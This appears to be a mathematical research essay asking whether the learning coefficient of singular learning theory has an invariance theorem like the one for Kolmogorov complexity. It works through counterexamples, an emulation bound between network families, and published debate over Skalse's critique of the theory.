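# Is There an Invariance Theorem for Learning Coefficients?

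## Kolmogorov's invariance theorem and the learning coefficient

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million alternating zeros and ones can be printed by a short program, so their complexity is low. A million coin flips almost never have a program much shorter than the flips themselves. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This is the invariance theorem, and it lets mathematicians discuss the complexity of a string without naming a language.

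The learning coefficient is a newer measure of complexity from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings compute the same function. It is the rate at which the share of parameter space that comes close to computing a given function shrinks as "close" becomes stricter. This rate changes when the network's architecture changes. Does any theorem limit that change, as the invariance theorem limits the change in Kolmogorov complexity from one programming language to another?

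Arguments about what a trained network will learn often assume that training favours a simple function among those that fit the training data. Some papers, such as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), propose the learning coefficient as the measure of that simplicity, so it matters how much the coefficient depends on the architecture.

### The shortest program and the choice of machine

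Let U be a machine that takes a string of bits as its program and either halts with an output or runs forever. The complexity of a string x relative to U is

K_U(x) = the smallest |p| such that U(p) = x,

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. If no program makes U output x, the complexity is infinite.

Each machine has its own K, and most machines are poor choices for measuring complexity because there are strings they cannot output. A universal machine U can run the programs of any other machine V once it has an interpreter for them. That is, for every V there is a fixed string i_V, the interpreter, such that U(i_V q) = V(q) for every program q, where i_V q is the interpreter followed by q.

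**Invariance theorem.** Let U be a universal machine in this sense and V any machine. Then there is a constant c such that K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x.

To prove the inequality, first suppose that V cannot output x. Then the right-hand side is infinite and the inequality holds. Otherwise, let q be a shortest program for x on V, so that |q| = K_V(x). Adding the interpreter in front of q gives i_V q, a program for U that outputs x and has length |i_V| + K_V(x). The shortest program for x on U cannot be longer than this one, so the inequality holds with c = |i_V|. The interpreter is the same for every x, so c does not depend on x.

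U reads a single string of bits, so it has to find where the interpreter stops and the program starts. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, solve this by numbering all machines and writing e zeros and then a one to call up machine number e, which takes e + 1 bits. Bédard (2025) gives a more compact code in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, a course that draws mainly on the standard textbook, Li and Vitányi's *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*. In this code, the machine's number is written in binary, preceded by a row of ones that gives its length. Machine number 1,000 takes 1,001 bits under the first scheme and 19 under the second.

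The proof also relies on q passing through unchanged. Bédard describes a machine that can simulate every other but fails the theorem because it accepts the guest program only in unary, as a row of ones whose length is the program's number. Translation therefore makes programs exponentially longer, whereas the theorem allows them to grow by at most a fixed number of bits for each simulated machine.

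If V is universal in the same sense, the argument runs the other way too, with an interpreter for U written for V. The two complexities then differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

Suppose each interpreter takes 2,000 bits and x has complexity one million bits on V. Its complexity on U then lies between 998,000 and 1,002,000 bits, so changing the machine changes the value by at most 0.2%. For a string of complexity one billion bits, the same 2,000 bits are only 0.0002%. For a string of complexity 500 bits, the theorem guarantees only that the complexity on U is at most 2,500 bits, which is a weak bound. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out that, for any one fixed string, a tailor-made language can make the complexity whatever its designer likes.

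Solomonoff (1964), Kolmogorov (1965) and Chaitin (1966) arrived at the theorem independently. Kolmogorov worried about the constant c. In a passage quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, he supposed that complexities would differ between "reasonable" machines by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be practically unique. This was an expectation about which machines people would find reasonable, and the theorem itself puts no upper bound on c.

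### Volume and the learning coefficient

With a neural network, a setting of the parameters takes the place of the program. Parameters are real numbers, so "the length of the shortest setting" has no meaning as it stands, and singular learning theory uses volume in parameter space instead.

A model family A, or architecture, consists of a space of parameter settings w = (w₁, …, w_d) and a map that sends each setting to the function or distribution it computes. A prior, a probability distribution over the settings, comes with it. Suppose that a function f generates the data. The divergence D(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the one that the network computes at w:

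D(w) = the average, over data from the truth, of log [ true probability / probability under w ].

D(w) is never negative, and it is zero exactly where w realises the truth. When the outputs carry Gaussian noise of variance one, D(w) is half the mean squared difference between the network's output and f. This is the usual training loss for regression, minus the part due to noise.

Now draw w at random from the prior. The volume V_A(f, ε) is the probability that D(w) falls below the tolerance ε. The cost at tolerance ε is

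S_A(f, ε) = −log₂ V_A(f, ε),

the number of bits needed to specify f in A to within ε. If one random draw in 1,024 comes that close to f, the cost is 10 bits. Lau and colleagues take the idea from the literature on minimum description length, which judges a hypothesis by how few bits it takes to write down.

The cost grows without limit as ε shrinks (unless a positive share of settings computes f exactly), so by itself it is not one number but a curve. Watanabe found the shape of the curve near zero. For small ε,

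V_A(f, ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. It is a positive rational number, written λ_A(f) to specify the family and the function. The multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d, and c is a positive constant. When m = 1, the logarithm disappears and the volume scales as ε^λ. Halving the tolerance then multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so, as Lau and colleagues put it informally, λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. A low λ means that a lot of parameter space lies close to the function, and in that sense the function is simple for this architecture.

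The law holds under conditions set out by Watanabe and listed by Lau and colleagues. The main ones are a bounded parameter space, a log-likelihood that is analytic in the parameters (it equals a convergent power series near each point), and a condition on its variance that holds automatically if some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution. Networks of ReLU units, whose response has a kink at zero, do not obviously meet these conditions. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, handles them by dividing the input space into regions on which each network is linear.

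Three very small families of models show what λ and m measure (the calculations were done for this report). Each family predicts y from a single number x with mean square 2, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. In all three, the true function is f = 0 and every parameter has a uniform prior between −1 and 1.

The first family predicts y = wx. Half the mean squared error is D(w) = w², so D(w) < ε exactly when |w| < √ε. A uniform draw of w satisfies this with probability ε^(1/2), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

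The second model predicts y = w²x, so D(w) = w⁴. Here D(w) < ε whenever |w| < ε^(1/4), which gives λ = 1/4. D is flatter around w = 0 than in the first model, so more of the parameter space has D(w) < ε when ε is small.

The third is a linear network with one hidden unit, y = abx, and D = a²b². The condition is |ab| < √ε. Write δ for √ε. If |a| < δ, any b will do, and this has probability δ. For a larger |a| the probability that |b| < δ/|a| is δ/|a|, and integrating this from δ to 1 gives δ log(1/δ). In total,

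V(ε) = ε^(1/2) (1 + ½ log 1/ε).

So λ is again 1/2, but m = 2. The logarithm appears because the true parameters form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, and the strips of nearly true parameters around them widen near their crossing point.

| Prediction | D | V(ε) | λ | m | V at ε = 10⁻⁶ | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wx | w² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.0010 | 10.0 |
| w²x | w⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.0316 | 5.0 |
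| abx | a²b² | ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.0079 | 7.0 |

The function is the same in every row, but its learning coefficient λ varies. The first two families have different λ, and the gap between their bit counts grows by a quarter of a bit each time ε halves. The first and third families have the same λ but different multiplicities, so the gap between their bit counts also grows, but very slowly, from 3.0 bits at ε = 10⁻⁶ to 3.9 bits at ε = 10⁻¹².

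For larger models nobody computes volumes in this direct way. Watanabe's method is to change coordinates until D becomes a single product of powers, u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), near each true parameter. Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that such coordinates exist. The change of coordinates stretches volumes by a factor that behaves like |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|, and then

λ = the smallest value of (h_j + 1) / (2k_j), over all coordinates j and all the patches that cover the solution set.

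The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates that attain this minimum in a single patch. The function a²b² needs no change of coordinates. Both k's are 1 and both h's are 0, so both ratios are 1/2 and m = 2. For D = w₁² + w₂², substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ gives D = u₁²(1 + u₂²). The stretching factor is |u₁|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. A second patch, with the roles of w₁ and w₂ exchanged, gives the same value. This agrees with the direct count, since the region D < ε is a disc of area πε.

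### Free energy

Learning theorists care about λ because it fixes what a Bayesian learner pays for complexity. Given n data points, the learner assigns them the probability that each w gives them, averaged over the prior. The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of that average, and between two architectures the learner prefers the one with the lower F_n. Watanabe's result, in the form that Lau and colleagues and Aoyagi both use, is

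F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_P(1).

Here w₀ is a parameter that realises the truth, and L_n(w₀) is its average loss on the data, so the first term measures fit. The next two terms are the complexity penalty. The last is a random term that stays bounded as n grows.

A shortened calculation shows where log n comes from (derived here, for m = 1, and with the random loss replaced by its average). Up to the fit term, the learner's probability for the data is the prior average of e^(−nD(w)). Integration by parts turns this into an integral over tolerances, ∫ n e^(−nε) V(ε) dε. Put in V(ε) = c ε^λ, and the result is c Γ(λ+1) n^(−λ), where Γ is the gamma function. Minus its logarithm is

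λ log n − log c − log Γ(λ+1).

So the constant c of the volume law affects only the constant term of the free energy, which does not depend on n. The factor e^(−nε) makes the contribution of parameters negligible unless D is of order 1/n or less, so n data points in effect set the tolerance at about ε = 1/n. For the family y = wx, a million data points add ½ log 10⁶ = 6.9 nats, or 10.0 bits, to the free energy, which matches the table's value at ε = 10⁻⁶. The full theorem must also account for the randomness of the data, and Watanabe's proof shows that, under his conditions, this randomness affects only the bounded term.

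### Why λ is at most d/2

Classical statistics mostly works with regular models, in which different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite. At the true parameter w\*, this matrix is the matrix of second derivatives of D. Near w\*, in suitable coordinates, D is therefore ½(μ₁u₁² + ⋯ + μ_d u_d²) to leading order, with every μ positive. The region D < ε is an ellipsoid with d half-axes √(2ε/μ_j), so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Hence λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the curvatures μ affect only c. The penalty in the free energy becomes (d/2) log n, the same as in the Bayesian information criterion, so each parameter adds ½ log n.

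For singular models d/2 is a ceiling. Carroll, in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, credits the general bound to Watanabe's 2009 book, and in the case that matters here the proof is short. Suppose that w\* realises f, that it lies in the interior of the parameter space, and that the prior density is positive and continuous there. Since D is never negative and D(w\*) = 0, the point is a minimum and the first derivatives vanish. Taylor's theorem then gives a constant C with

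D(w) ≤ C |w − w\*|²

throughout some small ball around w\*. Every w within distance √(ε/C) of w\* therefore has D(w) ≤ ε. That ball has volume proportional to ε^(d/2), and the prior gives it a probability of at least some constant times the same power. So V_A(f, ε) is at least a constant times ε^(d/2), and if λ were larger than d/2 the volume would eventually fall below this. Hence λ_A(f) ≤ d/2.

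Directions in which D is flatter than quadratic can only add volume and lower λ. The simplest example is a parameter that has no effect on D. If D depends on only r of the d parameters, and quadratically on those, λ is r/2, which is why Carroll interprets 2λ as an effective dimension. The effective dimension can be fractional. In the family y = w²x, it is one half, even though the single parameter does affect D.

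### One parameter or all of them

Many parameters w\* may realise the same f, and the valley may have a different shape around each. The local learning coefficient λ(w\*) is the exponent for the volume within a small ball around w\*. The global coefficient λ_A(f) is the smallest local coefficient among the parameters that realise f, because the region whose volume shrinks most slowly dominates the total volume when ε is small.

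Take D(w) = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ on an interval that contains both −1 and 1 in its interior (derived here). Both points realise the truth exactly. Near −1 the second factor is about 16, so the parameters with D(w) ≤ ε form an interval of length about ½ε^(1/2). Near 1 the first factor is about 4, and the length is about √2 ε^(1/4). The local coefficients are therefore 1/2 and 1/4, and the global coefficient is the smaller of them, 1/4. The interval around 1 is about 28 times as long as the other at ε = 10⁻⁴, and about 283 times as long at ε = 10⁻⁸. With plenty of data, a Bayesian learner puts nearly all its posterior probability near w = 1, although the two settings compute the same function.

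Unlike a Bayesian learner, gradient descent leaves a network at one particular parameter setting, which may be like the point −1 in the earlier example. Researchers therefore estimate the local learning coefficient, by sampling parameters near a trained network. At a parameter that realises f, the local coefficient is an upper bound on λ_A(f), possibly a loose one.

The learning coefficient does have some invariance already. Aoyagi proves that the prior makes no difference as long as it is positive at the point in question: close to the point its density lies between two positive constants, and constant factors cannot alter an exponent. Lau and colleagues prove the same for a change of coordinates. If a smooth map with a smooth inverse carries one parameter space onto another and preserves the loss, it stretches volumes near the point by a factor between two positive constants c₁ and c₂,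 so that

c₁ V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂ V(ε),

where Ṽ is the volume in the new coordinates, and λ and m come out the same. After taking −log₂, those factors become an additive constant in bits that does not depend on ε. The proof uses the inverse, though, and a smooth map with a smooth inverse can exist only between spaces of the same dimension. Two architectures with different numbers of parameters have no such map between them.

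## What an analogous theorem would have to state

Some bound on the difference between two architectures always exists. Suppose that A and B both realise f and meet the conditions for the ceiling of d/2. The two coefficients are then positive and no larger than d_A/2 and d_B/2, so

|λ_A(f) − λ_B(f)| < max(d_A, d_B)/2.

This bound is trivial, because it would hold even if the two coefficients were unrelated. It resembles the invariance theorem in that the constant on the right does not depend on f. For a network with a thousand parameters and another with a million, the constant is 500,000.

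Nobody can sharpen it without restricting the families (derived here). Take

y = w₁^q x₁ + ⋯ + w_d^q x_d,

where q is an odd number, the inputs are independent with mean zero and mean square 2, the noise has variance 1 and each parameter has a uniform prior between −1 and 1. An odd power maps that interval onto itself, so every q gives exactly the same set of functions. For f = 0 the divergence is w₁^(2q) + ⋯ + w_d^(2q), and the volume shrinks as ε^(d/2q). So λ is d/2 when q = 1, d/6 when q = 3, and as close to zero as one likes when q is large. Between the family with q = 1 and one with a very large q, the gap comes arbitrarily close to d/2.

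### What gives Kolmogorov's theorem its content

Kolmogorov's theorem would also be trivial if it covered only strings of up to a thousand bits. There are finitely many such strings, so their complexities on any two machines that can print them all differ by at most some constant, even if neither machine can run the other's programs. The theorem is not trivial because a single constant has to work for strings of every length, and complexity has no upper limit. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits, so at least one of those strings has complexity n or more.

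The two-sided theorem also compares only universal machines, since no constant makes up for a string that one of the machines cannot print.

For networks, then, we have to compare families that grow without limit. Let A₁, A₂, … be increasingly large networks of one design, for instance with k hidden units in A_k, and let B₁, B₂, … be the same for another design. Write λ_A(f, k) for the learning coefficient of f in A_k. A nontrivial theorem would have one constant for all k and would cover only functions that both A_k and B_k realise, since otherwise the volume near f is zero once the tolerance is small enough.

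### What the invariance theorem leaves open

Even a perfect counterpart would leave a lot undetermined, because the constant in the invariance theorem can be very large. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, takes a string s of a million coin flips and a natural universal machine, on which s almost certainly has no short program. He then builds a second machine that prints s when its program is the single bit 0, and runs the rest of the program on the first machine when the program begins with 1. The second machine is universal, since it can run any of the first machine's programs with one extra bit, and s has complexity 1 on it. The first machine can run the second one's programs only if its interpreter contains s, so the invariance theorem holds for this pair with a constant of about a million bits.

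*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* points out that a suitable machine can reverse the complexity order of two strings. A small extension of Müller's construction puts any finite list of strings in any order (derived here). Given a universal machine U and strings x₁, …, x_k, let V print x_j when its program is j − 1 zeros followed by a one, and let V run U on the remainder when the program begins with k zeros. Then K_V(x_j) = j for every string on the list, and every other string has complexity exactly k bits higher on V than on U.

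The choice of universal machine also affects predictions. Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence by averaging over programs, giving shorter ones more weight, so each universal machine gives a different predictor. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), these predictors converge, in a precise sense, as data accumulate. But Sterkenburg notes in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that for any two predictors, there are individual sequences on which their predictions never converge.

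Müller tried to give contrived machines little weight by letting universal machines emulate one another at random and counting how often each one came up, but the process has no stable long-run frequencies. He argues that every other attempt must fail too, because anyone can rename the output strings and get an equally good set of machines. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a machine amounts to choosing an encoding scheme, and suggests that it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is.

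In a network, the encoding is the map from parameters to functions, and a designer can tailor that as well (derived here). Replacing w_i^q by a_i + w_i^q in the family above, with a wide enough prior, gives the low coefficient to the function with coefficients a_i instead of to the zero function. An increasing analytic function can be flat to any chosen even number of derivatives at each point of any finite set, so a one-parameter family built from such a function can put any finite set of its members in any order of λ. Müller's machine saves a fixed amount on s, about a million bits, whereas a lower λ saves additional bits every time the tolerance shrinks.

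### Four forms worth testing

Four statements would each deserve to be called an invariance theorem if they held for a wide class of architectures.

- An additive bound: |λ_A(f, k) − λ_B(f, k)| ≤ c for every k and every f that both members realise.
- A factor bound: λ_B(f, k) ≤ a λ_A(f, k) + c, and the same with A and B exchanged, where a and c depend on neither k nor f.
- A fixed-tolerance bound: for a given ε, the costs S in the two k-th members differ by at most c(ε) bits, for every k and f.
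- An optimal family: one family U such that every A in the class has a constant c_A with S_U(f, ε) ≤ S_A(f, ε) + c_A, for every f that A realises and every ε.

The additive bound looks most like Kolmogorov's, but its constant is multiplied by log n, so the difference it allows grows with the number of data points n. If the bound held with c = 3, the complexity penalties of the two architectures could differ by 3 log 10⁶ = 41 nats, or 60 bits, with a million data points, and by 120 bits with 10¹². By contrast, changing the universal machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. Sterkenburg gives the general result behind this, which is that if a Bayesian mixture gives a predictor the weight w, the mixture's total log loss never exceeds that predictor's by more than −log w, however long the sequence.

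The additive bound is false for unrestricted families, as the power families above show (derived here). Let A_k and B_k be the k-parameter families with q = 1 and q = 3. Suppose f has s non-zero coefficients, all strictly between −1 and 1. Each contributes 1/2 to λ in both families, because w³ is locally linear away from zero. Each zero coefficient contributes 1/2 in A_k and 1/6 in B_k. The gap is therefore (k − s)/3, which for fixed s grows without bound as k increases.

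The fixed-tolerance bound fails for the same pair. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the number of bits needed to specify the zero function differs by 73 when k = 10 and by 838 when k = 100. The factor bound holds with a = 3 and c = 0, but a general odd q requires a factor of q, so no single factor works for all analytic families. Any theorem in one of these three forms needs either a condition on the architectures that excludes such reparametrisations or a constant that accounts for them.

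An optimal family is easier to get. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff present Kolmogorov's theorem as a result of this kind, the existence of a complexity that is smallest up to an additive constant. But no family U with a fixed number of parameters d_U can be optimal relative to all other families (derived here). U's outputs at D chosen inputs depend smoothly on its parameters, so when D is larger than d_U, the possible outputs have zero volume in D-dimensional space. Polynomials of degree below D can produce any D values at those inputs, and U can produce almost none of these combinations.

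A mixture succeeds for any list of families A⁽¹⁾, A⁽²⁾, … (also derived here). Draw i with probability 2^(−i), then draw the parameters from the prior of A⁽ⁱ⁾. At least a share 2^(−i) of the i-th family's volume near f survives in the mixture, so

S_U(f, ε) ≤ S(f, ε in A⁽ⁱ⁾) + i.

The i bits correspond to the interpreter in Kolmogorov's proof. They don't depend on f or ε, and λ_U(f) is at most the coefficient of f in each family on the list.

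This result has two limits. First, if the mixture is to be computable, the list cannot contain everything computable. Sterkenburg gives Putnam's diagonal argument, which
constructs, for any computable predictor, a computable sequence on which that predictor never converges. Each next bit is chosen to be one that the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. Kolmogorov's universal machine avoids this problem because it may run forever on some programs. A feedforward network always halts, and Müller notes that the class of machines that always halt has no universal member. Second, nobody in practice trains a mixture over all architectures, so it remains open whether any ordinary architecture comes close to doing what the mixture does.

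### The dispute over whether to expect a bound

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory cannot explain why neural networks generalise, because nothing in it links a low λ to a simple function. In the comments on the post, he calls it a type error to say a function has a low learning coefficient without naming an architecture.

That is correct, but it does not rule out an invariance theorem. A commenter under Skalse's post pointed out that Kolmogorov complexity also depends on a machine, and offered a "wild conjecture" that some monotone function of the coefficients stays between fixed limits for any two model classes. Skalse answered that this holds trivially, because the coefficient has a maximum and a minimum within each class. The commenter then suggested requiring the function to range over all real numbers. The logarithm does, and limiting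 the difference between the logarithms of two coefficients limits their ratio, which gives the factor bound with c = 0.

The same commenter expected a change of model class to shift every learning coefficient by about the same amount, so that only relative values would matter. In the power families the shift is (k − s)/3, which depends on how many coefficients of f are zero. Neural networks would need some special property for the shift to be uniform.

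Skalse's main exhibit is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃ x + θ₄θ₅θ₆ x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀ x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅ x⁴.

Given the single data point (1, 1), the model could learn 1, x, x², x³, x⁴ or many other functions. Skalse considers the constant the simplest of these and claims that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because the parameters around it can move in more directions without changing the function.

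The calculation does not support this (derived here). If the inputs take at least five different values and the prior is wide enough to contain the solutions in its interior, then D is small exactly when all five coefficients are close to their targets. Each coefficient has its own parameters, so the exponents add. A coefficient with a non-zero target contributes 1/2. A coefficient with a target of zero is a product of j parameters that has to be near zero, like ab in the family y = abx. It also contributes 1/2, with multiplicity j. So λ = 5/2 for every polynomial in the model, and only the multiplicity m varies. This multiplicity is 11 for the constant 1, then 10, 9, 8 and 7 for x, x², x³ and x⁴.

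A higher multiplicity means more volume, so the constant has more volume in this model. With a uniform prior between −2 and 2 on every parameter, a random draw is about 120 times as likely to have all five coefficients within 0.001 of those of the constant 1 as within 0.001 of those of x⁴. Skalse's count of directions is wrong for the zero coefficients, because setting one factor to zero frees all the others in that product. Both functions therefore have ten free directions at a typical solution. The claim also fails if the loss is measured only at the point (1, 1). The derivative of f(1) with respect to θ₁ is 1 everywhere, so the solutions form a smooth surface and all have λ = 1/2.

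A different example, derived here, shows that Skalse's general point still holds and a low coefficient need not go with a simple function. In the family y = θ₁ + (1 + θ₂³)x⁴, with the same prior, x⁴ sits at θ₂ = 0, where the cube is flat, and has λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The simpler function, the constant 1, sits at θ₂ = −1 and has λ = 1. Skalse called his polynomial model artificial, and said that in neural networks a low λ almost certainly does correlate with simplicity.

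Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, granted in his reply under Skalse's post that such models exist, but objected that λ was never meant as a model-free complexity of the function. He reads λ as a measure of how many bits it takes to find a parameter with D below 1/(n+1), given one with D below 1/n. By the volume law (taking m = 1), that step takes λ log₂((n+1)/n) bits. For λ = 10 and n = 1,000 this is about 0.014 bits, and all the steps from a thousand data points to a million add up to about 100 bits.

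This reading leaves out the cost of finding a nearly true parameter in the first place. For a small starting tolerance ε₀,

S_A(f, ε) ≈ S_A(f, ε₀) + λ_A(f) log₂(ε₀/ε).

An additive or factor bound on λ would control only the second term. Two architectures could have equal coefficients and still differ by thousands of bits in the first term, and only the fixed-tolerance and optimal-family forms cover that difference. Murfet's reply establishes that a theorem about λ would be about the number of bits refinement takes, but it gives no reason to think that these numbers are unrelated across architectures.

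Bushnaq (2025) is more hopeful in *From SLT to AIT*. He conjectures error bounds for translating between programs and networks. If they hold, replacing one with the other would be only a slightly bigger change than switching programming languages. He expects the conjecture to fail for arbitrary architectures, because his definition of a network also includes families of polynomials, which cannot run programs. The comparison with programming languages therefore depends on how well an architecture can emulate a machine.

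An earlier post by Bushnaq, *Proof idea* (2025), gives a reason to doubt an additive bound even between real architectures. It suggests that λ is related to program length in recurrent networks and to circuit size in feedforward ones. A short program can loop for any number of steps, while a circuit without loops generally needs more gates as the number of steps grows. If λ followed these two quantities, the gap between a recurrent and a feedforward architecture would be unbounded. Murfet replied under the post that the construction would show only that λ is at most something like the program length, and Bushnaq agreed that his wording had been a bit misleading. An upper bound that grows in one architecture and stays fixed in the other does not prove that the gap between the coefficients grows.

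## The cost of emulating one network family inside another

Kolmogorov's proof puts an interpreter in front of the program and counts the interpreter's length. For networks, the closest analogue of an interpreter is an emulation, a smooth map φ that sends every parameter setting a of family A to a setting φ(a) of family B that computes the same function. B usually has more parameters than A, and the emulation works only if the extra parameters take the values φ gives them. A learner in B must also find those values, at least approximately, and the difficulty of finding them gives an upper bound on λ_B(f).

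### The emulation bound

Let a\* be a parameter of A that realises f and has the smallest local coefficient, λ_A(f). Assume that

- a\* and φ(a\*) lie in the interior of their parameter spaces,
- both prior densities are positive and continuous there,
- D_B, the divergence in family B, has continuous second derivatives near φ(a\*), and
- the derivative of φ at a\* has full rank d_A, so that φ flattens no direction of A's parameter space.

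Then (derived here)

λ_B(f) ≤ λ_A(f) + (d_B − d_A)/2.

Because φ has full rank, there are coordinates (a, t) near φ(a\*) in which φ(a) = (a, 0), where t stands for d_B − d_A further numbers. Changing to these coordinates does not affect any exponent. Since φ preserves the function, D_B(a, 0) = D_A(a). The rest of the proof finds how far t can move from 0 before D_B exceeds the tolerance ε.

D_B is never negative, so it cannot be steep where it is close to zero. Let M be an upper bound on its second derivative in every direction near φ(a\*). For a step of length |∇D_B|/M against the gradient, Taylor's theorem gives

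0 ≤ D_B(w − ∇D_B(w)/M) ≤ D_B(w) − |∇D_B(w)|²/(2M),

and therefore |∇D_B|² ≤ 2M D_B. Putting this into the Taylor expansion in t gives

D_B(a, t) ≤ D_A(a) + √(2M D_A(a)) |t| + ½M|t|² = (√D_A(a) + √(M/2) |t|)².

The right-hand side is below ε whenever D_A(a) < ε/4 and |t| < √(ε/(2M)). Near a\*, the volume of the settings a with D_A(a) < ε/4 shrinks with exponent λ_A(f). The allowed values of t fill a ball whose volume is proportional to ε^((d_B − d_A)/2). V_B(f, ε) is at least a constant times the product of these two volumes, so λ_B(f) is at most λ_A(f) + (d_B − d_A)/2.

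The same bound can also be derived algebraically. The last inequality implies D_B ≤ 2D_A + M|t|², in which a and t appear in separate terms. In *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025) restate Shaowei Lin's rule that thresholds add when the variables separate in this way, and calculate that c linear conditions contribute c to the threshold. Their threshold is twice the learning coefficient, so the c conditions contribute c/2 to λ.

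Two of Watanabe's theorems are special cases of this bound. The first is λ_B ≤ d_B/2, which follows when A is a single point with no parameters, so that λ_A = 0. Kurumadani (2024) quotes the second in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*. It covers a family B that computes f for every nearby value of some of its parameters, provided that the other d₁ parameters are set correctly. Let A consist of the parameters that are free to vary. Every setting of A computes f, so λ_A = 0 again and λ_B ≤ d₁/2.

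### What the bound costs in bits

The constant (d_B − d_A)/2 does not depend on f, which is what an invariance theorem needs. The cost in bits is another matter:

S_B(f, ε) ≤ S_A(f, ε/4) + ½(d_B − d_A) log₂(1/ε) + C.

An interpreter adds the same number of bits whatever the program's length, but here each surplus parameter adds another half bit every time ε halves, because the learner has to set it to a precision of about √ε. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes a code for regular models that works this way. It records each parameter on a grid with spacing of about 1/√n, which takes ½ log n per parameter. The remaining constant C depends on the curvature M and so can depend on f.

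Whether the bound is any use depends on how far λ_A(f) lies below its own ceiling. Rearranged, it reads

d_B/2 − λ_B(f) ≥ d_A/2 − λ_A(f).

The gap between the coefficient and the ceiling never shrinks when a larger family emulates a smaller one. Suppose A has 1,000 parameters and λ_A(f) = 100. If B has 1,200 parameters, λ_B(f) is at most 200, while the ceiling is 600. If B has a million parameters, the bound from emulation is 499,600, which is only slightly lower than the ceiling of 500,000.

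The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from the bound for growing families. If B always needs twice as many parameters as A, the allowance is d_A/2, which grows with the network. We get a bound on λ with a fixed additive constant only if the two parameter counts stay within a constant of each other. The argument can run in both directions, as in Kolmogorov's two-sided theorem, only if the two families have equally many parameters, because a map of full rank needs at least as many dimensions at its destination as at its source. If two such families do embed in each other, applying the bound in each direction shows that their coefficients are equal.

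An upper bound for A carries over to every family that emulates A. For example, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a bound for three-layer networks with analytic activation functions. Adding (d_B − d_A)/2 to this bound gives one for any larger architecture that contains such a network and meets the conditions.

### When surplus parameters cost less

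Half a unit of λ per parameter is the highest price, and many parameters cost less. Factor analysis, a statistical model rather than a network, gives a case with exact published values. It explains p observed variables by k hidden factors and has the covariance matrix diag(ψ) + ΛΛᵀ, where ψ holds p noise variances and Λ is a p × k matrix of loadings. A model with r factors sits inside one with k factors, with the surplus columns of Λ set to zero. For a typical truth with r factors, Drton and colleagues prove that the k-factor model has

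λ = [p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1)]/4.

With ten variables and one true factor, λ is 10 in the one-factor model and 14.5 in the three-factor model. The larger model has 20 more parameters, so the emulation bound on its λ is 20.

The figure is lower because a surplus loading enters the covariance only through squares and products, so it can be as large as ε^(1/4), rather than √ε, before the error becomes noticeable. Repeating the proof with this wider thickening adds a quarter per parameter and gives a bound of 10 + 20/4 = 15 (derived here), close to the true 14.5. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, finds a similar reduction for a broad class of models. Under his conditions, a parameter that first affects the likelihood at order q counts as 1/q of an ordinary one.

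Symmetries also tighten the bound (derived here). Suppose that B can emulate A in many ways, smoothly parameterized by r extra numbers s. Then A together with s is a family with d_A + r parameters and the same coefficient λ_A(f). If the map from these parameters to B's has full rank, the bound improves to λ_A(f) + (d_B − d_A − r)/2. For example, the family y = abx emulates y = wx by setting a = w/b for any fixed nonzero b. For f = 0, a single choice of b gives λ ≤ 1, but letting b vary makes r = 1 and gives λ ≤ 1/2, which is the exact value. Adding units to a network can make r large.

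### Why the conditions are there

Each of the following small examples breaks one condition and also breaks the bound (derived here).

The map w = v³ emulates the family y = v³x inside y = wx, and it is smooth, one-to-one and exact. Both families have one parameter, so the bound would require the coefficient of f = 0 in y = wx to be at most its coefficient in y = v³x, that is, 1/2 ≤ 1/6, which is false. The power families can violate the bound because the map fails the full-rank condition. Its derivative, 3v², is zero at v = 0, the parameter value that gives f.

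The bound λ ≤ 1/2 for a one-parameter family can fail if the true parameter is not an interior point. Suppose a coin shows tails with probability t, where t has a uniform prior between 0 and ½, and the true coin never shows tails. Then D(t) = −log(1 − t), which is about t for small t, so V shrinks in proportion to ε and λ = 1. The bound fails because t = 0 is at the edge of the parameter space, where D can have a non-zero slope without going negative.

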